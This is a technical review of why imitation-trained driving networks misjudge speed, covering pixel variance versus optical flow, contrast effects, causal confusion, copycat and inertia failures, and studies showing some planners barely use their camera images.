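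Some animals compensate. *Multi-camera real-time three-dimensional tracking of multiple flying animals* reports that electrical signals in the fly's visual system grow with the square of contrast when contrast is low, as the correlator predicts, but it also cites research in which honeybees' flight speed hardly changed over a large range of contrasts. Chen, Mandel and colleagues found that fruit flies combine comparisons between pairs of points in the image with comparisons between triplets. In a model of the flies' turning responses, the correlation between the signal and the true speed of moving photographs was 0.44 for pairs alone and 0.54 with triplets included, because the triplet signal cancelled some of the variation between scenes.

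### What optical flow leaves undetermined

A perfect normalised detector would still face the aperture problem. An image has two dimensions, and the brightness constancy equation becomes

∂I/∂t + u ∂I/∂x + w ∂I/∂y = 0

where u and w are the horizontal and vertical speeds of the image. This is one equation with two unknowns. When a small window contains only a straight edge, the motion across the edge is visible but any motion along it is not. To find the full flow, a system has to combine several edges or find a corner.

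On a straight road, an unbroken lane line points towards where the car is heading, so the flow runs along the line and the line looks the same at any speed. It contributes almost nothing to flow or pixel variance, although it is often the boldest feature in the image. A dashed line gives much more information about speed because the ends of the dashes move.

The flow from forward movement also depends on distance, not just speed. In the standard equation for optical flow, given in *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* (Layton and Steinmetz, 2024), doubling both the car's speed and every distance leaves the flow unchanged. Flow alone is enough to estimate a turn, but estimating forward speed requires some knowledge of scale. The networks that Layton and Steinmetz trained on flow estimated the direction of travel and the rate of rotation, but not forward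 speed.

A car can get the scale from its camera. If the camera is at a known height and angle above a flat road, each row of the image corresponds to a known distance, and the motion of the road surface in the image gives the speed. A network could learn this relation from recordings made with one type of car. It would then misjudge speed in a taller vehicle, and it would make smaller errors on hills or with a heavy load in the boot.

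Flow estimation also relies on brightness constancy, which moving shadows, reflections and flickering lamps violate. Flow is still the better cue in principle because it records direction and, after normalisation, does not register low contrast as low speed.

### How human drivers judge speed at low contrast

People also misjudge speed when contrast changes. *Effect of Contrast on Human Speed Perception* (Stone and Thompson, 1992) reports that Thompson found in 1982 that striped patterns of lower contrast appeared to move more slowly, at least when fewer than eight stripes passed per second. Stone and Thompson then showed six people two striped patches at once and asked which moved faster. A patch with 70% contrast had to move 35% slower, on average, to appear as fast as one with 10% contrast. Five of the six people showed the effect consistently. Their judgements were about as precise as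 when the contrasts were equal, so they were not simply guessing.

This suggests that the human visual system corrects for contrast only in part. Thompson and Stone (1997), in *Contrast Affects Flicker and Speed Perception Differently*, explain how that could happen. If the raw motion signal grows as a power of contrast, dividing it by contrast raised to a smaller power removes only part of contrast's effect. For example, if the signal grows as the square of contrast and the divisor as the power 1.5, halving the contrast still lowers the result by 29%.

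Their own experiment showed that partial correction cannot be the whole explanation. All eleven people tested with drifting stripes saw the fainter ones as slower, but in a separate test with stripes that flickered in place, nine of them saw the fainter ones as faster. Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2005), in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast*, confirmed that fast-moving patterns can also look even faster when they are faint.

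Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, argued that drivers in fog speed up because they think they are going far more slowly than they are. But earlier simulations of fog had reduced contrast equally across the whole scene. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, points out that this is more like looking through a fogged-up windscreen than driving through fog.

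Pretto and colleagues compared the two conditions in a driving simulator with a screen that filled almost the whole field of view. They matched the overall contrast, so that moderate fog and a moderate uniform reduction differed only in how contrast varied across the scene. In one experiment, twelve drivers judged which of two scenes moved faster. In another, ten other drivers tried to hold target speeds of 40, 60 and 90 km/h without a speedometer. These are the averages over the three target speeds, in km/h.

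| Visibility | Speed that looked equal to the clear reference | Speed driven |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 | 85.1 |
| Moderate fog | 54.7 | 77.3 |
| Severe fog | 41.7 | 70.9 |
| Moderate uniform reduction | 95.5 | 93.6 |
| Severe uniform reduction | 95.2 | 101.3 |

A scene in simulated fog looked as fast as a clear scene that was moving faster, so drivers overestimated their speed and drove more slowly. When contrast was instead reduced equally at all distances, they underestimated their speed and drove faster. The size of the effect may differ on real roads, because visibility in the simulated fog was only 30 or 10 metres and the roadsides had no trees or signs.

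Even in clear conditions, drivers averaged 85.1 km/h when their target speeds averaged 63 km/h. Human speed perception is therefore an imperfect standard for driving networks. A designer may prefer a network to use flow, as people are thought to do, but that would not guarantee the right speed.

Pretto and colleagues attribute the difference to the pattern of contrast. In fog, the nearby road at the edges of a driver's view stays clearer than the distant road in the centre. When they tested this with an artificial "anti-fog" that hid nearby surfaces more than distant ones, drivers sped up from 67.9 to 104.4 km/h. Culham considers the explanation plausible but notes that contrast also varied with distance and between the upper and lower parts of the view, so further experiments would have to separate these factors.

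An invented example shows how two measures of motion could respond to the same fog in opposite ways. One part of the image shows the road 5 metres ahead, moving at 100 pixels per second, and another shows a building 50 metres away, moving at 20. With equal contrast, their average speed is 60 pixels per second. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the road keeps 86% of its contrast and the building keeps 22%. If each part is weighted by its remaining contrast, the average speed rises to about 84 pixels per second, because the road now has most of the weight. Assuming the same texture and no saturation, the total standard deviation across the two parts falls by about a quarter. The contrast-weighted average errs in the same direction as the drivers in simulated fog, while pixel variance errs in the opposite direction.

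## Why does imitation training favour such a cue?

The case that behavioural cloning favours pixel variance as a throttle cue rests on three premises:

1. Two cues that predict the driver's commands equally well receive the same loss.
2. Drivers change the throttle slowly, so a car's present speed predicts it well.
3. Pixel variance is an easily computed sign of present speed.

If all three hold, training does not favour using true optical flow for the throttle. The 2018 experiment did not test this argument, so the evidence comes from other networks, most of which drove in simulators or controlled simulated robots.

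### When two cues receive the same loss

Consider a toy network with only two weights, whose throttle is

w₁f + w₂p

where f is a flow signal and p is a signal from pixel variance. Suppose that in every recording f equals the car's speed s, p is three times as large, and the driver's throttle equals s in suitable units. The network's throttle is then (w₁ + 3w₂)s, and the loss is zero whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 uses only flow. Setting w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/3 uses only variance. Any mixture on the line between them also fits the recordings perfectly.

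How training mixes the two signals depends on the starting weights and the strength of the signals. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁. Training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, where variance supplies 90% of the throttle. If fog then halves p and leaves f unchanged, the throttle falls to 55% of its correct value, even though the network still receives a perfect flow signal.

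In a deep network, the early layers also have to learn to extract each signal, so a cue that takes fewer steps to compute probably gains influence sooner. Once the network can predict most of the driver's throttle from that cue, little error remains to train it to use another.

If the recordings include the same speeds in fog and sunshine, on gravel and on smooth tarmac, pixel variance predicts the throttle less accurately than flow corrected for contrast, so the loss favours flow. The two cues are closest to equivalent when a fleet records in similar places and weather.

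### Repeating the previous action

A driver who gives 30% throttle now will usually give about 30% a tenth of a second later. An imitator can therefore learn to repeat the expert's previous action instead of responding to the scene, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the "copycat problem" in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and pulls away when the light turns green. If the only actions are braking and accelerating, repeating the previous action matches the driver at every moment except when the driver switches. A car driven by this rule would keep braking and never pull away.

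For a minute of such driving recorded ten times a second, the copying rule gets 598 of 599 decisions right, or 99.8%. A network that used the light but misread it in 1% of frames would get about 99% right. The loss would therefore favour copying, even though a network that copies doesn't respond to the light. In this example copying predicts better than the misread light, whereas the first premise has the two cues predicting equally well.

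Wen and colleagues propose that copying arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the network can easily recover past actions from its inputs. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, a 2021 paper on the same problem, notes that imitators commonly learn to recover these actions from a series of observations, so the network doesn't have to receive them as numbers. On the model cars of the 2018 experiment, the motor setting was close to a speed setting, so a measure of how fast the image is changing almost reveals the previous command. A throttle based on pixel variance could therefore be a form of copying, though nobody tested the 2018 network for it.

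Wen and colleagues looked for copying in networks they trained to control six simulated robots from the two latest observations. They measured how accurately a separate small network could predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The mean squared prediction error was 3.3 times lower for the imitator on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 38 times lower on a humanoid. Across the tasks, imitators tended to earn lower rewards the more predictable their actions were relative to the expert's. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

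As with other shortcuts, ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that a copycat has a low loss on held-out recordings as well as on its training data.

The second premise is less likely to hold for road cars than for the model cars. At 50 km/h, a driver may be accelerating, cruising or coasting to a stop, and the throttle differs in each case. Current speed predicts throttle best during long stretches of steady driving, which can make up much of a dataset.

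### How the training task affects motion detectors

Computing pixel variance is simpler than computing forward speed from optical flow, which supports the third premise. But networks do learn direction-selective detectors when their training requires them.

In *Your head is there to move you around*, Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate an agent's own motion (its direction of travel, head rotation and walking speed) from short videos of a simulated environment. The clips had ten frames at a nominal 30 frames per second, like those in the 2018 driving experiment. The network's units developed motion responses resembling those of neurons in the primate dorsal visual pathway, which processes motion. They found no such motion representations in a control network trained to recognise human actions in Kinetics400, a collection of ordinary videos, so training on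 moving images was evidently not enough to produce them.

The choice of videos also mattered. One of the group's comparison methods trained networks without self-motion labels. It produced filters selective for edge orientation but not for direction of motion when applied to human-action videos, and both kinds of selectivity when applied to the simulated self-motion videos. The result therefore supports a combined effect of task and data and does not isolate the effect of the task.

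Brain-like motion detectors seem more useful for estimating turns than for estimating speed. Across the networks and layers in the study, those that more closely matched neurons in MST, a motion area of the brain, tended to estimate sideways head rotation more accurately. The correlation between match and error was −0.69 for rotation but only −0.13 for speed. For MT, another motion area, the correlations were −0.64 and −0.40. This evidence is indirect, because none of these networks controlled a throttle, but it fits the finding that the 2018 network used direction for steering only.

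### Causal confusion

Copying is one case of a more general problem, in which a cue predicts the driver's action because it results from that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical example with two identical networks. One is trained on images of the road with the dashboard masked out, while the other also sees a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Both reach a low training loss, but the second drives worse despite having more information, because it has learned to brake only when the indicator is already on.

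"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" uses the term "causal misidentification" for cases where a cloned policy fails because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. The paper divides the inputs into causes, which influence the expert, and nuisance variables, which do not. The previous situation and action affect both, so a nuisance variable can be correlated with the expert's current action. This correlation persists in held-out recordings but can break down once the network drives.

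Drivers respond to their speed, so speed is a real cause of the throttle setting. Pixel variance is a sign of speed, but it also depends on contrast and texture. Changing the contrast while keeping the speed constant distinguishes the effect of variance from that of speed. A network using raw variance would then change the throttle, even though a driver who judged speed accurately would not.

De Haan and colleagues tested their account on five tasks. These were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, they added the previous action to the input, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. The networks in both versions had the same design, learned from the same demonstrations and reached almost zero error on held-out data. But the networks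 that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, they had a lower validation loss than the others but scored worse in play.

For realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues point to results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When it drove, it scored about half as well on distance and had roughly twice as many interventions and collisions. De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion. The network with history did worse on all three driving measures, but the spreads were wide, with 6.49 ± 5.72 collisions with history and 3.38 ± 2.55 without. Faults other than causal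 confusion could also make a network drive worse when given more information.

In the altered MountainCar task, neither of two statistical analyses of the recordings would have identified the true causes. The two causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654, so choosing the strongest correlations would have ranked the nuisance variable above a real cause. A standard causal test first accounts for the previous state and action. All three variables then shared less than 0.03 bits with the expert's action, so the test would have rejected them all as causes. It failed because MountainCar has no randomness in its motion, so the previous state and action already determine the current state.

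Their remedy uses intervention to choose which input variables the network should rely on. They first train a single network to work with any subset of the variables. A random mask hides some variables in each training example, and the network also receives the mask. With 30 variables there are about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) masks, too many to try one by one. The program instead runs the network in the task with a sample of masks, records the total reward from each run, and fits a score with one weight per variable. It then samples promising masks more often and selects the best. Alternatively, it can ask an expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions vary most between masks.

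The reward-based version of the method identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of trial runs. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched the performance of networks that used the same compressed images without the added symbol. Expert queries also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but not in the Atari games.

This remedy requires each input variable to represent only one factor. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A camera-based network would need separate internal variables for flow and pixel variance before a mask could remove one of them. The trial runs would also have to take place in a simulator, because the network would drive dangerously with some masks. De Haan and colleagues validated the method only in simple settings and left realistic driving to future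 work.

### The inertia problem

A throttle failure of this kind appeared in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues trained networks to imitate an automated expert. Each network received one camera image, the car's measured speed and a navigation command, such as "turn left at the next junction". Codevilla and colleagues found that the car often failed to move off again after stopping, which they called the inertia problem.

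When a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, a recording at ten frames per second contains 300 frames of the wait. In 299 of them, the car is still stationary in the next frame. A rule linking low speed to no throttle is therefore right more than 99% of the time during the wait. A network that estimated speed from pixel variance could learn the same rule, because the variance of a stationary scene is close to zero.

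To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues added a second output that predicted the car's speed from the image. This output shared its image-processing layers with the driving outputs, so training pushed those layers to represent visible signs of speed, such as bends, free space ahead and the state of traffic lights. They reasoned that the network would then depend less on the measured speed.

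They tested it on NoCrash, their benchmark of 25 routes at each of three traffic levels. A run succeeds only if the car reaches its goal in time without a significant collision. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, first in the town and weather used for training, then in a new town with new weather.

| Traffic | Training conditions, without branch | Training conditions, with branch | New conditions, without branch | New conditions, with branch |
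|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The branch helped in every case, but it did not eliminate the inertia problem. Training on more of the same data did not help. Codevilla and colleagues compared versions with the branch trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving. On empty streets in the training conditions, the 10-hour version succeeded in 97.3% of runs and the 100-hour version in 96.3%. In the new town and weather, the success rates were 90.7% and 55.3%, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 4% with 10 hours of data to 42% with 100.

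Not every timeout is caused by inertia, but Codevilla and colleagues counted inertia cases separately, as runs in which the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds. These cases also became more common with more data. Driving data consist mostly of a few simple behaviours, so each extra hour mainly repeats these and adds few of the rare cases that would contradict a shortcut.

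In the training conditions, the 100-hour version crossed 27% of lights on red, compared with 47% for the 10-hour version. In the new conditions, however, it crossed 78% on red, compared with 64% for the 10-hour version. It obeyed fewer lights there even though it stopped for too long more often, which suggests that something other than the lights was controlling many of its stops.

Random chance in training also affected the throttle. Two versions trained on the same 10 hours of data and differing only in their random seed failed in different ways in dense traffic. One used more throttle and hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger and ran out of time more often. This supports the first premise, that the same loss and data can lead to different driving rules.

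Reducing one of these kinds of failure can increase the other. In a later CARLA study, *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) note that a car that uses more throttle to avoid inertia is more likely to hit other cars. They therefore add the two failure rates when comparing methods. A lower inertia rate alone does not show that a network has learned when to go.

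### Is the problem causal?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that imitators learn to rely on previous actions but dispute the causal explanation. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, a form of distribution shift. In behavioural cloning, it arises when the learner's own actions lead it into states that the expert rarely or never visited (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

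In Spencer and colleagues' example, a network has learned that a driver who is braking usually continues to brake. If it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input and makes further braking more likely. The car then diverges from anything the expert did.

A known result bounds how fast such errors can build up. Let T be the number of decisions in a journey and ε the error rate on situations from the recordings. The expected number of errors is at most about Tε if the network can always recover, but the upper bound rises to T²ε if one error can lead to any number of others. For example, a journey of 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.1% should contain about one error on average if errors stay isolated, but about 368 if the first error makes every later decision wrong.

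Spencer and colleagues object to de Haan and colleagues' use of the word "confounder". Two variables are confounded when the relation between them in the recordings differs from the relation in a controlled experiment, typically because of a hidden common cause. In de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the supposed confounder is the previous state and action, and Spencer and colleagues argue that both are observed. If so, behavioural cloning would find the expert's policy given unlimited data covering every situation. They therefore attribute the cloned policy's failures to limited data or to a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. They agree that a hidden common cause would harm performance even with unlimited data.

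To test this, Spencer and colleagues trained imitators on standard control tasks with and without the previous action. In MountainCar, the average score was −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, compared with −99.6 for the expert. The difference was also small in four other tasks. The score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and from 3,353 to 2,919 for a four-legged one, but these results varied so widely that chance could explain the differences. They also report that behavioural cloning gave reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different network designs, even where earlier studies had found it weak.

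These results show that access to the previous action does not always lead to harmful copying. They are weaker evidence about driving from a camera, because the control tasks gave the network the full state, while a camera image leaves out things such as what is behind a parked lorry. Spencer and colleagues consider these benchmarks too easy for the failures seen in real driving to appear.

One proposed remedy uses a simulator to measure how often the network encounters each situation, then weights the expert's recordings to match. If a situation makes up 1% of the expert's driving and 5% of the network's, its recordings count five times as much in training. This works only if the expert visited every situation that the network reaches. If the recordings contain no fog, for example, reweighting them can't teach the network to handle it.

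For pixel variance, the two diagnoses are partly compatible. De Haan and colleagues' account explains why variance can replace speed as a cue without raising the loss. Spencer and colleagues' account explains how the resulting error can grow when the network controls the car. Fog does not result from the network's driving, so feedback cannot start this error, but it can change its size. One could tell the two diagnoses apart by training a large network on recordings in which contrast varies independently of speed. If its throttle stopped depending on contrast without any search for causes, better data coverage would be a sufficient remedy for this cue.

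### How a speed error feeds back

A simple model shows how feedback affects the error. Let v be the car's speed in metres per second and c the contrast of the scene relative to the recordings, so that c = 1 in training. The car's apparent speed to the network is cv, as it would be if the cue were based on the standard deviation of each pixel before saturation. All the coefficients are invented.

Suppose drag decelerates the car at 0.1v, where v is its speed, and throttle is measured by the acceleration it produces. A driver holding a steady speed applies a throttle of 0.1v, so faster driving goes with more throttle in the recordings. A network that could estimate speed perfectly would learn to apply a throttle of 0.1 times the apparent speed. In training conditions, this would exactly cancel the drag at any speed, so the car would not tend toward any particular speed.

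Now suppose that the recorded speeds average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and that the cue has random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Of the variance in the cue's readings, 4/(4 + 1) = 80% comes from real differences in speed. To minimise squared error, the network should therefore respond to only 80% of any deviation from the average, which gives a throttle of 0.2 + 0.08cv. Ignoring the random errors, which average out, the car's speed changes at

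dv/dt = 0.2 + 0.08cv − 0.1v

The speed settles where this equals zero, at v = 0.2/(0.1 − 0.08c). For c = 1, this is 10 m/s. If contrast halves, the steady speed falls to 3.3 m/s. As the car slows, the image changes less, which further reduces the throttle. A car that enters the low-contrast scene at 10 m/s initially slows by 0.4 m/s each second, and after ten seconds is travelling at about 7 m/s.

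A road with bolder texture might give c = 1.25. At that value, the throttle's response to speed exactly cancels the drag, and the remaining constant of 0.2 keeps the car accelerating without ever reaching a steady speed. After a minute, it would be going 12 m/s faster. In practice, the acceleration would eventually stop because the cue saturated or the engine reached its limits.

The constant also determines whether the car can start from rest. Without it, the equation is

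dv/dt = 0.08cv − 0.1v

At v = 0 both terms are zero, so a stopped car stays stopped, as in the inertia problem. Recordings of long waits could produce this, because a network trained on them learns to give no throttle at low apparent speed. The car would then need another cue, such as a green light, to pull away.

A policy that uses the same cue to correct towards a target behaves differently:

dv/dt = 0.2(11 − cv) − 0.02v

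Here the throttle falls as apparent speed rises. The target is slightly above 10 to offset drag, and the car again settles at 10 m/s when c = 1. When contrast halves, it settles at 18.3 m/s, because the network accelerates to make up for an apparent loss of speed. The table compares the final speeds, in metres per second.

| Relative contrast c | Throttle rises with apparent speed | Throttle corrects towards a target |
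|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| 1.25 | No equilibrium | 8.1 |

The direction of the effect depends on whether the network gives more or less throttle when apparent speed rises, not on the lower drag in the correcting example. With the original drag of 0.1v and a target of 15, halving the contrast still raises the final speed from 10 to 15 m/s. A 10% loss of contrast changes the car's speed by 29% under the first policy, because feedback amplifies the error, and by 10% under the correcting policy. In fog, however, the correcting policy's error is more dangerous because the car speeds up as visibility falls.

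Imitation training can teach a network to respond to higher speed with either more throttle or less. In recordings of steady driving on many roads, higher speed goes with more throttle. The relation reverses in recordings of a driver holding one speed over bumps and dips, because the driver presses harder when the car slows. The loss favours whichever relation dominates the data, and a network can learn different relations at different speeds.

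The 2018 network gave more throttle when clips looked faster, as in the first equation. On its model cars, the motor value worked much like a speed setting, but the same feedback applies. Setting the speed to 2 + 0.8cv gives the same equilibria, up to the car's top speed. The strength of the response is unknown. If the throttle were 0.8 + 0.02cv, with most of it coming from other cues, halving the contrast would reduce the speed only from 10 to 8.9 m/s.

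## What sets the speed in current driving models?

Many current planners receive the car's speed as a number, through ego status or ego history (a record of the car's own recent positions and speeds), rather than having to infer it from pixels. Fog and flickering light do not distort these numbers as they distort pixel variance. A plan can still go wrong if it follows the car's present speed when the scene calls for a different one. This fault is related to the pixel-variance finding but does not replicate it, because here the speed reading is accurate and the plan relies on it too heavily.

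A car's planned path should depend partly on its present speed. On an open road, a car at 10 metres per second should cover about 40 metres in the next four seconds, and a car at 5 metres per second about 20. But if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane 20 metres ahead, both cars should stop short of it, so the planned distance should depend on how far away the lorry is. Scenes like this can show whether a planner responds to the obstacle or just continues at its present speed. They are rare in recorded driving because human drivers usually slow down well before they get that close.

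### Plans made without images

AD-MLP (2023), a small network that received ego status and the car's past path but no images, matched leading planners on nuScenes. Li and colleagues questioned the use of the past path because the human driver, not the model, produced it in the recordings. Their version, Ego-MLP (2024), uses only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command. Its planned positions over the next three seconds were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. VAD and UniAD, two camera-based planners that also received ego status, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres. Versions without ego status averaged 1.25 and 1.03 metres.

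The images did help UniAD keep its paths off the edge of the road, which this score doesn't measure. Ego-MLP's paths hit the edge in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD.

Li and colleagues also altered the inputs of the trained VAD planner. When they blanked the images, it detected nothing, but its plans hardly changed. A false speed of 100 metres per second made it plan wildly impractical paths. The blank-image result is more worrying, because a false speed would mislead any planner, whereas a planner that used the scene should have planned much worse without it.

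Models that combine images with language show the same pattern. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several driving agents on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large dataset of real driving. The full agent received camera images and a text description of the car's state, history and navigation goal, and it wrote out its reasoning before planning. It scored 92.4 in a closed-loop test in which other traffic did not react to the car. An agent trained without images or reasoning scored 92.5, while one that had both but no text description scored 79.2.

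The blind agent's score shows that a planner can pass this test without images, but the full agent may still have used the images it had. To check, Song and colleagues gave the full agent images of a contradictory scene, and its score fell only to 92.3.

### Driving from memory

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, was partly a response to the ego-status problem. It excludes scenes that a car could handle by continuing at the same velocity. The planner receives one real moment from a recording and plans the next four seconds. A short simulation then checks whether the car would collide or leave the road, and measures its progress and comfort, while other road users move as they did in the recording. A simple network that receives only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100.

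In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how much of a high NAVSIM score depends on seeing current traffic. They started from DrivoR, a planner that compresses its camera images into 64 sets of numbers called tokens. They ran DrivoR's image encoder on earlier drives from the training data and stored the tokens as memories, along with the car's position and heading. Their modified planner, MemoryDrivoR, uses the current ego status and up to ten memories recorded within 20 metres of the car's position, each from a different drive. It receives no images of the test scene.

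The memories from earlier drives show the road layout and how busy the place tends to be, but not where other cars are now or whether the light is red. A trained compression step also removes some information about the vehicles and people present on those drives.

This table compares DrivoR with cameras, MemoryDrivoR, and DrivoR with neither images nor memories. All three receive ego status.

| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
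|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |

On NAVSIMv1, cameras raise the score by 20.8 points compared with having neither cameras nor memories, and memories alone raise it by 18.2 points, or 88% as much. Memories provide only 47% of the cameras' benefit on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator, and 52% on RealEngine, which runs 14 NAVSIM scenes in closed loop. RealEngine also has 21 safety tests with added road users, where the planner scored 53.8 with cameras but 28.1 with memories, which is lower than the 39.2 it scored with neither.

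Löwens and colleagues looked at NAVSIM scenes where MemoryDrivoR stopped at a crossing or a red light. In most of them, the ego status at the start already showed that the human driver was braking. A car travelling at 8 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second each second will stop in four seconds, after 16 metres. If a memory shows a crossing ahead, the planner can produce almost the right four-second plan by continuing that braking, without seeing the pedestrian or the light. MemoryDrivoR also tended to drive slowly where traffic is usually dense, which avoided collisions but slightly reduced its progress.

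Each Bench2Drive scenario starts with the car stationary, so a model can't infer from the ego status what an expert driver was about to do. The routes are also much longer. Those that MemoryDrivoR completed averaged about 110 metres and 79 seconds, but it completed only 21 of the 220 without a violation.

A long test is not enough by itself. In HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, MemoryDrivoR drove for up to 56 seconds per scenario and still scored 32.2, compared with 36.4 with cameras. Löwens and colleagues suggest that these scenarios are easy because they come from only 12 mostly straight routes.

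MemoryDrivoR scores well on NAVSIM because the benchmark rarely requires a response to current traffic, so the result is evidence about the benchmark more than about any model. The camera-based DrivoR scores much higher than MemoryDrivoR on Bench2Drive, which suggests that it does use its images to respond to traffic. The NAVSIM result also does not mean that DrivoR had memorised the test locations. When Löwens and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of its training data, its NAVSIMv2 score on Pittsburgh scenes rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

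### Taking the images away from a trained model

Researchers have to change a particular model's inputs after training to find out which ones it uses. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with the three-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA. The model receives one front-camera image and a text prompt with the car's current state and its history over the previous three seconds. The researchers left the prompt unchanged and altered or removed the image.

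The open-loop test used nuScenes, and the closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, which simulates dangerous situations such as a stationary vehicle in the car's path. A higher safety score is better.

| Image | Open-loop error | Closed-loop safety score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |

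Removing the image raised the open-loop error by 7.1%, or about two centimetres. An engineer who looked only at this test would hardly notice that the image was missing. The closed-loop safety score fell by 14.6%, and He and colleagues conclude that interactive driving depends more on vision than predicting a recorded path does. It is plausible that vision matters more in closed loop, but the two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that it matters twice as much.

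The model collided in 76.6% of runs with a clear image, and that rate rose by 2.7 percentage points without one. Because the model collided so often even with the image, the small increase suggests that the image did little to make the model's driving safer, not that the model drives well without vision.

The image had some influence. In one run with a stationary vehicle ahead, the car began to slow down when it had the image but continued along its path without it. Other changes to the image had less consistent effects. Severely blurring the image lowered the safety score by 31.5%, more than removing it did, while shuffling large blocks of it raised the score by 8.0%. He et al. suggest that the shuffled image made the car drive more cautiously. They tested only one model and gave no confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be noise.

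### An obstacle the model registers but does not stop for

The reason is obvious when a car fails to brake after losing its images, but there are several possible reasons when it has clear images and still hits an obstacle. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these reasons in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, which studies Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA model that writes out its reasoning before it generates a path.

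They distinguish three conditions for a safe response. Evidence of the obstacle must be available, meaning that one can recover it from the model's internal representation of the images. The part of the model that generates paths must be capable of producing a safe stop. Finally, the evidence must have authority over the action, so that adding the obstacle changes the path enough. In simplified notation, its authority is

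Δ = D(q(o₁, e), q(o₀, e))

where o₁ and o₀ are the camera images with and without the obstacle, e is the ego history, q is the distribution of paths that the model generates, and D is a measure of how much two distributions differ. If adding an obstacle leaves the paths unchanged, Δ is zero. In practice, Cercola and colleagues measured simpler effects, such as the change in how far a path reaches. They call it a "perception–action binding gap" when the evidence is available and a safe path is possible, but the evidence has too little authority.

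#### Is the evidence available?

Cercola and colleagues built pairs of scenes in CARLA that were identical except that one contained a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. They ran the model on 144 obstacle scenes from six sites. In 58.1% of the sampled paths, the car's outline overlapped the obstacle at some point. At six new sites, the figure was 65.0%.

A linear decoder, trained to detect obstacles from a weighted sum of the model's internal values, reached an AUC of 0.998. This means it scores a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one 99.8% of the time. Yet every obstacle scene at 8 to 12 metres produced paths that entered the obstacle. Most paths at 8 metres braked almost to a stop, but too late.

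Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that a high AUC shows that the information is present in the model but doesn't show that the path generator uses it. The AUC also concerns only whether an obstacle is present. Deciding whether to brake also requires information about whether the vehicle ahead is stationary.

#### Does the car hit the obstacle in closed loop?

A model that plans a path into an obstacle might still correct the plan as the car approaches, so Cercola and colleagues ran Alpamayo-1.5 in a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings. They placed a stationary vehicle in the lane 40 metres ahead and compared each run with the same scene without the vehicle. Over 24 scenes, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 75.0).

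The car had room to stop. The constant deceleration needed to stop from speed v within a distance d is

v²/(2d)

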